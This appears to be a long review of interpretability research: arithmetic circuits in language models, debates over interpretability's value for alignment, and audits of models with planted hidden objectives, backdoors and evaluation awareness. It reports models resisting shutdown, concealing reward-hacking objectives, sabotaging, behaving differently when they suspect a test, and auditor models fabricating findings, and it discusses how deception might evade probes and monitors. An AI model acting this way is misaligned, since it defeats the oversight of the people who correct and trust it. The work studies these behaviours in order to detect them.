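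The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text that contained no written sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year, 1995, which is the sum of 36 and 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The lookup step is therefore a general part of the model and not a memorized response to arithmetic questions.

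When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, its answer gave the method people use, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. The graph showed no such procedure, so an engineer who relied on that answer would have misunderstood how the model adds.

### When a wave has no use

Periodic patterns are so common that finding them proves little. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined in *Convergent Evolution*, including some that are not transformers. They also found these patterns in a simple count of how often each number appears in the training text, which involves no model.

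They then trained probes to predict a number's remainder from its vector, in models with about 300 million weights. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, a probe for the last digit scored 85 on a transformer. A probe on an LSTM, an older kind of network, did no better than chance, although the LSTM's wave with a period of 10 was stronger. The LSTM's vectors for numbers with the same last digit varied so much in other ways that they overlapped with the vectors for numbers with other last digits.

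Fu and colleagues criticize earlier work, including the studies by Nanda and Zhou, for inferring modular structure from waves. This is a fair general warning, but it does not overturn those studies' main results, because both groups also removed waves and measured how much worse the models performed.

The usable structure does carry over between models from 124 million to 671 billion weights, where probes recovered remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. Probes for 3, 7 and 9 stayed near chance in the 300-million-weight models. The periods in language models thus reflect the decimal system, unlike the seemingly arbitrary frequencies of the one-layer model.

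Grokking did not carry over in the same way. Fu and colleagues saw the waves and the probe scores improve smoothly as a transformer learned from ordinary text, and Nikankin and colleagues saw heuristics build up gradually in Pythia-6.9B. The amount of data probably explains much of the difference, since Nanda and colleagues found that the delay between memorizing and generalizing disappears even in the small model when it has enough examples.

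### Six months after August

Questions about months test the one-layer algorithm more directly, because months start again after 12. Llama-3.1-8B also represents months on a circle. If it used the Clock, it could answer "What month is six months after August?" by rotating August halfway around the circle.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that the model instead treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14 by ordinary decimal addition, and then converts 14 to February. When they patched the relevant activations from a question about months into an ordinary addition prompt, the model usually gave the sum, such as 14, and never a month. Patching from 6 + 8 into a question about months produced "February".

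The model uses the same small set of neurons for problems about months, weekdays and hours as for plain addition. Ablating 28 neurons in layer 18 cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while ablating the other neurons in that layer, about 99.8% of the total, cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with different periods, including 2, 5 and 10. Within each group, the neurons' outputs add up to a vector whose angle represents the sum. This looks more like a shared procedure than a collection of separate rules, at least for this step.

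Feucht and colleagues' work on Llama may also show how a large model carries out the multiplications in the trigonometric identities. Llama's gated neurons multiply two quantities. On questions about months, weekdays and hours, the first quantity depends on one number and the second on the other in about 17 of the 28 neurons. But on plain sums, both quantities depended on both numbers in every neuron, so the match with the identities is incomplete. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and did not work out how it converts 14 to February.

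Many of the mistakes occur in that conversion. The model often got questions such as "twenty months after October" wrong, but patching showed that it had already computed the correct sum (here 30) for 63% of such questions. An engineer trying to fix these answers would therefore do better to work on the conversion than on the addition.

The one-layer model was useful mainly as a source of hypotheses. Kantamneni and Tegmark took the Clock algorithm from it, and it gave other researchers a reason to look for circles, for several frequencies working together, and for neurons that each handle one frequency. All of these recur in some form in much larger models. But the one-layer model suggested the wrong algorithm for arithmetic with months of the year, the task most like its own, and the researchers discovered this only by intervening on the large model.

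## The argument that interpretability helps many alignment plans

The studies described so far explain how models copy text, choose names and add numbers. None of these abilities is dangerous, and understanding them does not in itself make a model safer. Many researchers justify such work more indirectly. They argue that nobody knows which plan for keeping advanced AI safe will succeed, but that understanding how models work would help with most of the plans, so it would be worth having that knowledge before anyone settles on one.

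It is uncertain which alignment plans will work. Dung and Mai (2025) compared seven alignment techniques in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* and concluded that each could fail under some plausible condition.

*A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022) is a widely discussed list of about 20 arguments for how interpretability might help, from detecting deception to helping rival developers trust one another. Neel Nanda, who later led Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, compiled it. One of the arguments is that no list should be needed, because it is hard to see how understanding these systems could fail to help. A small discussion group rated the arguments and gave its highest rating to the one that interpretability would speed up other alignment research by showing why a model gives bad answers.

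In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) went through Nanda's list and argued that a simpler method would probably do better for almost every purpose. The dispute depends largely on how much researchers would have to understand for each use, which varies widely.

### Auditing a model before release

A developer could examine a finished model and release it only if it seems safe. Auditors would have to understand nearly everything that might matter before clearing the model, because any part they left out could be dangerous. They need to find only one problem to show that the model is dangerous, so Nanda listed detecting deception as a separate, easier goal and suggested that looking at random parts of a model might be enough.

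Whether inspecting part of a model would be enough to find a deceptive behaviour depends on how many neurons the behaviour uses. If auditors inspected a random 1% of the model's neurons, they would have an 87% chance of including at least one neuron from a behaviour that used 200, but a 6% chance if it used six. Researchers have found circuits of both sizes in Llama models, although those circuits handle grammar, not deception.

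The auditors would also have to recognise what they had found. Segerie points out that a feature for guns may only help the model identify guns, and that danger comes from how parts combine. There might also be no deceptive plan to find. Segerie quotes the safety researcher Evan Hubinger's argument that a model could obey its overseers because it has concluded that obedience is a good way to gain influence, without ever having planned to betray them later.

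In 2023, auditors relied on testing behaviour, and Segerie expected that a company that discovered deception would do so by ordinary prompting. Interpretability has since contributed to real audits, though in a supporting role. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by the DeepMind team, describes how Anthropic's researchers used a steering vector to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware that it was being tested, which exposed misbehaviour that the tests had missed. The Anthropic researchers had only a very incomplete understanding of the model's internals. They used the general idea from earlier research that concepts are often directions, and did not need an account of any particular circuit.

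### Monitoring a model in use

Nanda's list has no separate entry for monitoring a model after release, although this is probably now the use with the best evidence. A monitor has to detect a certain kind of prompt or activity quickly and at low cost. It can do this without anyone knowing how the model produces its answers, and even a crude deception detector like the one Sharkey and colleagues describe could be useful.

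DeepMind's linear probes already do this well for harmful requests, and they are cheap to run. According to Robert Wiblin's 2025 podcast interview with Nanda, having a second language model check every exchange might cost 100 times as much.

Segerie's preferred alternative was to read the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Segerie estimated about a 60% chance that dangerous planning by near-human-level AI would show up in this text. Fabien Roger, who had proposed the hypothesis, estimated 20%. Reading the chain of thought has since proved very informative, and Nanda recommends trying it before anything more complicated. But Nanda also called it "very fragile". OpenAI's o3 already used shorthand such as "poly not work, try different", and later models might reason in vectors instead of words.

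A probe does not depend on written reasoning, but it needs labelled examples. These are easy to write for harmful requests but not for a capable model secretly working against its developers. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* warns that a lie detector could excel on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and then miss strategic deception.

### Giving better feedback during training

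Developers train chat models partly by rewarding answers that people like. If they could see how a model reached an answer, they could reward it for being right for the right reasons. This would not require understanding the whole model, but it would require a signal that stays accurate when the model is trained against it. When developers penalise a model for setting off a deception detector, it may learn either to stop deceiving or to deceive in a way the detector misses.

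Nanda was therefore sceptical of using interpretability tools in training and preferred to save them for the audit. If the tools are kept out of training, a model gets no feedback on how its thoughts look from inside, so it would have no reason to disguise them. Nanda compared this to having one's mind read by aliens with unknown instruments. Others in the discussion group favoured using a detector from the start of training. They argued that a model would have to deceive clumsily before it could deceive well, so the detector might steer training away from deception before the model could learn to evade it.

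Backup heads like those in GPT-2 Small are a reason for caution, because penalising one head or neuron during training could move an unwanted behaviour elsewhere in the model instead of removing it.

Segerie suggested rewarding good steps in the written reasoning instead. Since then, the case for using internals has become stronger in at least one area. Training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave much more widely. Dung and Mai cite evidence that representations of "evil" personas cause this, and think developers could probably prevent it by changing those representations, which are a much more specific target than deception in general.

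### Explaining incidents

When a model does something alarming, its developer needs to know whether it was pursuing a harmful aim or had misunderstood its instructions. Even a very incomplete explanation of that one incident can rule out one of these possibilities.

In tests by Palisade Research, models resisted being shut down before they had finished a set of maths problems. Nanda told Wiblin that a DeepMind colleague, Sen Rajamanoharan, investigated by reading the models' chain of thought. The models seemed to treat finishing the problems as required. When Rajamanoharan told them that allowing the shutdown was more important than the task, the resistance fell to zero.

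This supports Segerie's view, since the investigation did not use the models' activations. But the written reasoning would not have been enough without the experiment. In other research that Nanda describes, models sometimes said that magnesium has a larger atomic number than aluminium and said the opposite when the question was reversed, giving reasons for both answers.

Studying a model's internals is more useful when the model writes no reasoning or when changing the prompt does not answer the question. For example, in Anthropic's study of why harmful framing made Claude 3.5 Haiku choose wrong answers, knowing what particular attention heads do helped directly. Findings about small components are therefore probably more useful in such cases than in monitoring.

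### Predicting how later models will behave

Research on small models should be most useful for prediction. Forecasters need a pattern that continues as models grow, not a complete account of any one model. Nanda's example was the sudden formation of induction heads, which showed that models may gain abilities rapidly during training.

Segerie replied that researchers had detected the jump by measuring loss and copying, and that interpretability had only explained it. Researchers had also observed grokking before anyone worked out its mechanism. Segerie asked whether there were any counterexamples.

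There are a few modest examples. Wang and colleagues used their knowledge of a circuit to predict naming errors, and Merullo and colleagues used theirs to repair a model's performance on the colour task, but both studied models that already existed. Trott's results on when previous-token heads develop may extend to larger Pythia models, but those heads are not a dangerous ability.

Research on small models has also led to wrong predictions, for example that large models would depend on induction heads to learn from examples. Of the five uses, prediction seems to have improved the least since 2022.

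### Adding up the chances

A long list of possible uses sounds reassuring because only one of them has to work. Suppose each of the five has a 10% chance of making a decisive difference. This number and the others in the example are invented. If the five are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

Now suppose instead that all five depend on one condition, which has a 20% chance of being met. If it is met, each use works half the time, independently of the others. Each still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is only

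0.2 × (1 − 0.5⁵) ≈ 0.19

Extending the list to 20 uses would raise the result of the first calculation to 88%, but the second would stay just under 20%. The length of Nanda's list is therefore weak evidence for the value of interpretability unless its entries can succeed separately.

The two cases also call for different research. If the uses share a condition, raising the chance that it is met from 20% to 40% would double the total to 39%. But making one of the five uses always work when the condition is met would raise the total by less than one percentage point.

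### What the shared condition might be

One requirement the five uses might share is near-complete understanding of a model. In a reply to Segerie, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that interpretability that builds up from components is probably useful only if it meets a very ambitious standard. Researchers would have to explain almost any randomly chosen part of a model, with explanations that account for well above 99% of its performance as measured by loss. Greenblatt estimated that explaining a model with a trillion weights would take at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. If all five uses required this, they would largely succeed or fail together.

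Probes and steering vectors have since proved useful with far less understanding, so some uses of interpretability, in the broad sense, could succeed even if complete reverse-engineering fails. This is compatible with Greenblatt's view, since he was more optimistic about methods that start from high-level concepts than about those that start from components. Probes and steering vectors are closer to the concept-based methods, so their success is only weak evidence that studying individual heads and neurons will be useful.

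Auditing, monitoring and training feedback all depend to some extent on a less demanding condition, that dangerous behaviour leaves a trace people can recognise in the model's activations. A model that learned to disguise its activations could defeat all three at once. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* accepts that undetectable deception is possible in principle but argues that trained models won't necessarily contain it, because training tends to produce special kinds of algorithm.

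Explaining an incident depends less on such a trace, since the researcher already knows something happened and can vary the prompt. Prediction depends mainly on whether patterns in small models continue in larger ones. If only auditing, monitoring and training feedback depended on the 20% condition, and the other two uses were independent, the total in this invented example would be 33%.

People also have to act on what researchers find. Segerie quotes Rohin Shah of DeepMind, who objects that a developer could have skipped the audit if the model is safe, and that if the developer holds back a dangerous model, a less careful company may still release something similar. An audit can still help if it shows the developer how to fix the model or persuades other companies to wait. But a commenter on a later post by Nanda doubted that evidence from inside a model would convince people who had not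 seen the model misbehave.

### Whether researchers should spend their time on something else

A list of interpretability's benefits leaves out its drawbacks. Even a good chance of helping would not justify the work if something else would help more. Segerie noted that 14 of the 16 final projects in one AI safety training programme in 2023 were about interpretability. Segerie also warned that understanding models better could help developers make them more capable, and could give people a false sense of control.

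Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, replied that this was the wrong way to judge basic science, since nobody could have described the uses of electricity before anyone understood it. Nanda's list gives this reply some support, because even a leading researcher did not single out monitoring, which became one of the most practical uses of interpretability. But Ngo's argument would justify almost any basic research, so it cannot show how many people should work on interpretability. Ngo agreed that too many junior researchers were choosing it.

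Shah took a position in between, hoping that interpretability would give researchers new abilities they could use to build alignment techniques, but thinking it very hard to predict what those abilities would be. Shah still wanted more projects with a practical task, such as fixing a fault in a model, because failing at the task would show that the researchers had not understood the model. By then, Shah had become less excited about working out circuits for simple algorithms by hand, since these projects kept using the same established techniques.

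### One safeguard among several

Some people go further and argue that no one can know whether to trust a model without examining its internal processes. They reason that a deceptive model could output whatever its developers wanted to hear, but that its internal processes would be much harder to fake.

Nanda used to believe this argument but rejected it in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). Behaviour can mislead, but interpretability has equally serious problems that the argument leaves out. The tools miss things, researchers have no known correct answers to check them against, and it is extremely hard to prove that a model contains no mechanism for deception. Nanda doubted that any current approach would be highly reliable for systems far more intelligent than people, and suggested a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for high reliability.

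One commenter argued that understanding 99.9% of a model would be enough, because developers could run only the part they understood. The person who replied agreed in principle but estimated that existing explanations accounted for only 20 to 50% of the tiny parts of models they covered.

Nanda still thinks interpretability belongs in a portfolio of safeguards, but has moved towards uses that do not all depend on near-complete understanding. The interview with Wiblin summarises the change as a move from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

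A portfolio has the same weakness as the list, because its safeguards may fail together. Dung and Mai imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together one time in ten billion if the failures were independent, but one time in ten if they always coincided.

Dung and Mai also looked for shared weaknesses in real techniques by judging each against seven conditions that might defeat it. Their example of interpretability was finding directions for concepts such as honesty and using them to change the model. They judged it vulnerable if a model becomes deceptive early in training or draws dangerous lessons from its alignment training. They judged ordinary training on human feedback vulnerable to both of these conditions and three others. Interpretability would therefore help under those three conditions, but not against early deception, which is a large part of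 why people want interpretability.

Dung and Mai propose covering that gap by adding debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. They knew of no highly capable general model that had been trained with debate.

They based these judgements on reasoning rather than experiments, and describe them as highly uncertain. They also assumed that interpretability would keep working however capable models became. Models get harder to describe with learned features as they get larger, which gives some reason to doubt this assumption.

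## Finding problems that nobody specified in advance

Developers cannot write labelled examples for a linear probe when they do not yet know what is wrong with a model. Interpretability has its best chance of being worth the effort here, because developers have little information with which to build simpler detectors.

Some researchers test whether auditors can find an unspecified problem by planting one in a model and not telling the auditors what it is. The researchers know what they planted, so they can be certain whether the audit succeeded. But planted problems may be unusually easy to find, because training a model on a narrow topic leaves traces in its activations that basic tools can detect even when the model is processing unrelated text. Audits of real models involve realistic problems, but nobody has a list of those problems to check the results against.

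A success can also mean different things. Researchers may have used interpretability to find the problem, or to explain something people had already noticed. A method that needs fewer resources might have worked as well. The tool may draw heavily on research on neurons and small models, or hardly at all.

### A hidden objective and four teams

In the best-known test with a planted problem, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku to seek high scores from reward models (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). Developers train reward models to imitate human ratings, then use them to grade a chat model's answers during training.

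The training began with documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. According to them, reward models favour recipes containing chocolate and dislike advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found it. The fourth could only converse with the model and did not find the objective.

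The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data, so it is hard to say how much interpretability contributed. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that earlier successes on this model depended crucially on access to the training data, where a team could read about the Oxford study.

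The SAE had also been trained on the invented documents. When other researchers gave automated auditors an SAE trained without those documents, the auditors failed. The original SAE may therefore have worked partly as a complicated way to search the training data.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B and tried an ordinary SAE that had not been trained on the documents. They added up each feature's activity at the point where the model begins its answer and looked at the 20 most active features. One was active on the invented documents and wherever the model exploited a bias, for instance when it gave a country's population in brackets or recommended a film for no reason.

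Sheshadri and colleagues already knew which biases to look for when they got this apparent success with SAEs. In the original Llama model, the same feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor who relied on its label would probably have ignored it. The researchers say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that did not already know about the biases.

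Marks and colleagues found two prompting tricks that made their model reveal something about reward model biases, one in 1.2% of attempts and the other in 11.4%. Neither trick worked on the Llama replica after its final round of concealment training.

### Turning activations into text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed the natural language autoencoder, which describes an activation vector in ordinary sentences, then checks the description by trying to rebuild the vector from it. It uses two copies of the model under study and does not need a dictionary of features.

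1. The first copy, the verbalizer V, receives the activation h in place of the vector for one token in its prompt. It writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The second copy, the reconstructor R, contains only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads z, without seeing h, and produces a vector R(z).
3. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared error |h − R(z)|². The reconstructor learns directly from the error. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for descriptions that lead to smaller errors.

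If a description contained nothing useful, the reconstructor could do no better than guess the average activation. The developers therefore measure quality as

1 − (average of |h − R(z)|²) / (average of |h − average h|²)

The reconstruction score is 0 for guessing the average and 1 for perfect reconstruction. Both copies first train on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote, which gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raises the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

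One demonstration uses a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description at the end of that line mentions a rabbit before Claude Opus 4.6 has written the second line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and reconstructed an activation from each version. They used the difference between these activations as a steering vector. Opus stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense.

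Training does not reward the verbalizer for accurate descriptions or readable English. The two copies could develop a private code, in which words have meanings for the reconstructor that a person wouldn't guess. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning of the text.

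False statements are a more serious problem. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Such errors are common, and they did not become rarer with training. Statements about a passage's general theme are more reliable than names or quotations, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens.

Auditors usually care about claims about what the model believes or intends. They can't check these against the text, as they can with claims about the text itself. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it could add a plausible inference of its own.

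The method is only loosely related to research on small components. Like an SAE, it compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but it does not separate the model into heads, neurons or circuits, or describe the steps a model follows.

### An audit without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with the hidden objective because it gave them a test with a known answer. The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could always talk to the model, and in different runs it also had a natural language autoencoder, an SAE or a search tool for the training data. The researchers trained the autoencoder and the SAE only on general text, not on the invented documents.

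To succeed, the agent had to establish that the model treated its habits, such as putting chocolate in odd recipes, as known biases of reward models. Noticing the habits was not enough. Agents with the natural language autoencoder could do this without any training data. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and found descriptions of this as a known reward model bias.

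The SAE did not reliably help in any version of the test. It had features for particular habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but apparently none for the idea that connected them. An SAE can only learn a feature for something that appears often enough in its training data. The verbalizer began as a copy of the model being examined, so its weights already contained what that model had learned about the Oxford study.

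The test favoured the new tool in two ways. The researchers had found that the previous grading rules gave too little credit to evidence from a model's internals, so they added a clause that rewarded it. They also applied the tool at a layer where earlier work had found features for reward model bias. When they trained a version of the tool at a later layer, its descriptions mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Auditors looking for an unknown problem would not know which layer to choose, and training a tool for every layer would take a lot of compute.

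A simple search did at least as well when the agent could search only the documents from the first stage of training. The agent often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately, and the natural language autoencoder added nothing. When the agent could also search the later training data, it spent most of its time there and did worse, apparently because it assumed that bad behaviour comes from the later stages. The autoencoder helped in that case, but it did not significantly increase the number of separate habits the agent found in any condition.

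### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Auditors have an easier task if they also have the model from before the suspect training, because they can look for what changed instead of searching billions of weights for anything unusual. Anthropic compares this to a programmer reviewing only the 50 lines that differ in a new version of a million-line program.

Shone and Dunlap made this comparison neuron by neuron in models that researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) to misbehave. Some had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. Others had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, or had picked up a trait from another model's apparently unrelated output. Comparing each neuron with its version before fine-tuning revealed neurons responsible for the new behaviour and helped an auditor find that behaviour from the weights.

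Fine-tuning had largely reused functions that neurons already had, so an auditor can describe the original model's neurons once and use those descriptions for every model derived from it. Of all the tools tested in audits, neuron descriptions are the most directly connected to the study of single components. But it isn't clear that auditors need neurons, because averaging the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations over ordinary text can also reveal the topic of a narrow fine-tune.

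It is less obvious which other methods could have produced the study's second result. Developers sometimes train a model to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, in this case about cybersecurity, and treat lower test scores as a sign that the training worked. Shone and Dunlap examined public models trained this way and found that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Nobody had planted this problem, and it could not have been found from the test scores alone.

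Small interventions can fail completely without an earlier version of the model or a known trigger. In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried in *Ghost Hunt* to switch off backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion weights. They built a steering vector from six general questions that Anthropic had used to detect backdoored models, and it worked no better than random directions. A vector built from the trigger worked better, but someone who suspects that a downloaded model has a backdoor would not know the trigger.

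### What auditors can find by conversation

Interpretability tools also have to compete with agents that only talk to a model. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an Anthropic agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations at once. It found seven of ten behaviours researchers had planted in test models. In Claude 4, it also found behaviour nobody had planted, including the "spiritual bliss" state, in which conversations drift towards mystical themes.

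In January 2026, Anthropic reported a blind test of its audits on five versions of an internal model. It had trained three of them to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and the other two were harmless. The audit caught all three models trained to sabotage and flagged neither of the harmless ones. The three were easy to detect because Anthropic had not trained them to hide the sabotage.

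Problems are much harder to find when a model conceals them. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as hidden loyalties or opposition to AI regulation. None of the models admits its behaviour when asked. An audit's success rate depends heavily on how the researchers trained the behaviour in, which is a reason to distrust any rate from a single test model, including the Oxford study's.

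Rosu and Wang (2026) report in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* that the auditing systems companies now use largely fail on the *AuditBench* models trained most thoroughly in concealment. They tried to produce a better auditor by training Claude Haiku 4.5 on practice audits. Their first two reward schemes backfired because the model learned to make up alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established.

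Training the auditor worked better when a judge compared two investigations of the same model and half of the practice models had nothing wrong with them. The resulting auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and rarely reported problems in harmless models. The earlier failures matter for interpretability because an agent biased towards alarming results can find apparent evidence for one in almost any list of feature labels or activation descriptions. Tests on planted problems seldom penalise this unless they also include models without problems.

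### When Claude Sonnet 4.5 suspected a test

The best-known use of interpretability in a real audit began with Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, but the model sometimes remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Running more tests of the same kind could not show whether the model's behaviour had improved or it had become better at recognising when to behave well.

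To suppress this suspicion, Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness from the model's activations and ran the tests again. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

The comparison shows that the 0% score was less reassuring than it seemed. But the 8% does not measure how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, because steering can change a model in unintended ways and the tests used situations designed to elicit misbehavior.

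People had noticed the model's evaluation awareness by reading what it wrote. Steering then uncovered misbehaviour that ordinary tests had missed, so interpretability contributed to the discovery but did not make it alone. The obvious alternative, writing more realistic tests, requires no access to activations, but testers have to guess which details reveal that it is a test, and a more capable model may notice details they overlook.

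The tool uses little from small-component research beyond the idea that concepts are often directions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* uses the case to argue for simple methods of this kind.

### Suspicion that Claude Opus 4.6 did not write down

Sonnet 4.5 gave its testers a hint of its evaluation awareness, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 that never appears in its writing. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair. Opus did not blackmail Kyle, and its written reasoning did not mention a test, but a description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

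Nobody can directly check what a model believes, so the researchers tested whether the descriptions changed when the model's suspicion that it was being evaluated should have changed. For each transcript, they obtained descriptions at 50 random tokens of the model's response and counted the transcript as "aware" if any description referred to an evaluation.

They first compared tests with real use. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the model counted as aware of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those ten it never mentioned a test in writing. It also counted as aware in two of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude for coding, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

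They also steered the model with a vector, which they computed by subtracting its activations on a matched control prompt from its activations on a prompt announcing a test. Adding the vector made the descriptions mention evaluations more often on all six tests, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Finally, they had Claude rewrite test questions to sound more natural. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. On 11 evaluations, measured awareness fell or stayed the same, though several of the drops were small enough to be due to chance.

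Together, these results are good evidence that the descriptions follow something real. They are much weaker evidence about how common the suspicion is. Counting a transcript if any of 50 descriptions mentions a test magnifies small errors. If just one description in a thousand did so by mistake, the share of transcripts wrongly counted would be

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

The comparison with real use also relies on a small sample. Two cases out of 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation score of just over 5% may be no different from the rate in ordinary coding.

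The method also missed cases in the test with Kyle, where Opus wrote that it suspected a test more often than the descriptions detected this suspicion. Random sampling explains part of the gap, because a remark about testing takes up only a few of several thousand tokens. But even descriptions of tokens right next to such a remark did not mention evaluation. So if the tool finds nothing, an auditor cannot conclude that the model suspected nothing.

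Asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test might work as well, and so might a linear probe, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not run that comparison. They point out that a follow-up question works only if the model answers honestly, and that it lets the model reconsider the whole conversation and form a suspicion it did not have at the time.

The method also produces a lot of text. At about 500 tokens per description, covering every token of a 10,000-token transcript would require five million tokens of explanation, so auditors have to choose which parts to read.

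Even so, the case for looking inside models is getting stronger. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also describes a growing need to explain real incidents, which often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

### Answers in Russian and a rigged calculator

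The audit of Opus 4.6 also covered problems that people had noticed but could not explain. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The eventual language appeared in descriptions of the model's activations long before the answer began, as though the model had classified the user as not really an English speaker. One prompt that led to a Russian answer mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced vodka with champagne.

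This pattern suggested that someone had translated some training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. The researchers searched for such examples and found them. This is the best confirmed of the unplanned cases, because the explanation led to a checkable prediction about something outside the model. Someone might have found the same examples by searching for prompts and answers in different languages, but they would have needed to think of it.

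In another case, an explanation could easily have gone wrong. Researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum to solve with a code tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning that the tool had returned a different number. At the token where it gave the answer, descriptions of its activations referred to deception.

The references appeared only at that token and not before it, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had probably registered the discrepancy as it answered. An attribution graph supported the explanation that the model had worked out an answer ending in 91 while reading the question, and later attended more to that result than to the tool's. An auditor in a hurry might have reported instead that the model had planned to deceive the user.

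Researchers found the problem through automated conversations, used the new descriptions from natural language autoencoders to come up with a possible explanation, and tested it with a graph of SAE-like features. The last step comes from the work on one-layer models. The natural language autoencoder paper recommends this order, with the descriptions as a convenient source of hypotheses and slower methods to check them.

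### A villain among the features

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) is probably the strongest example of small-model research helping to explain a safety problem. Other researchers had discovered emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training, by observing what models did. The OpenAI study reported an explanation for why it happens.

*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes how the team compared the model before and after the harmful training. They selected the SAE features whose activity had changed most, then steered with them to see which affected misbehaviour. The tenth feature on their list was the most effective at making the original model misaligned.

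In the original training text, this feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Among jailbreaks, it was most active on those that tell the model to play a different character. The team concluded that the feature represents a kind of character and named it the "toxic persona" feature. On this account, narrow training on bad examples makes the model act more like a character who would give bad answers in general.

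The steering result matters more than the feature's name. Raising the feature's activity produced misbehaviour in a model that had never had the harmful training, so the feature was more than a side effect of that training. The name is a judgement based on a selection of texts, though several kinds of text supported it.

*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* describes a partial replication in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Researchers fine-tuned the models on harmful data such as bad medical advice, averaged the resulting change in activations, and looked for SAE features that pointed in a similar direction. They found features for villains and gaslighting, so the result is not limited to one company's model.

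The replication also suggests how much the SAE added. Researchers can compute the average change in activations without an SAE, and could probably use it as a steering vector by itself, but it doesn't come with a description. The SAE connected the change to villains and jailbreaks, so researchers could see what kind of thing had gone wrong.

### Whether SAEs are better at discovery

These cases also test the argument that SAEs are useful for discovery rather than for detecting known concepts. The persona feature and the question-mark feature that exposed a flaw in DeepMind's data support this argument, but the audits of Claude 3.5 Haiku do not. This may be because some researchers could narrow their search more than others. OpenAI's team had a model from before the harmful training and knew what kind of misbehaviour to steer towards, so they needed to examine only the features that had changed.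 The automated auditors had neither advantage, and their SAE probably lacked the feature they needed. On this evidence, SAEs are more useful for explaining a change that someone has noticed than for finding a problem without such a lead.

Choosing the right feature takes more than reading labels. In a preliminary study from May 2026, researchers at Anthropic described two features that both respond to "green", promote words for green and are active when a model answers a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red". Suppressing the other did not change the answer, because that feature concerns the codes that web pages use for colours. Suppressing it did change the answer when the question asked for the code for green.

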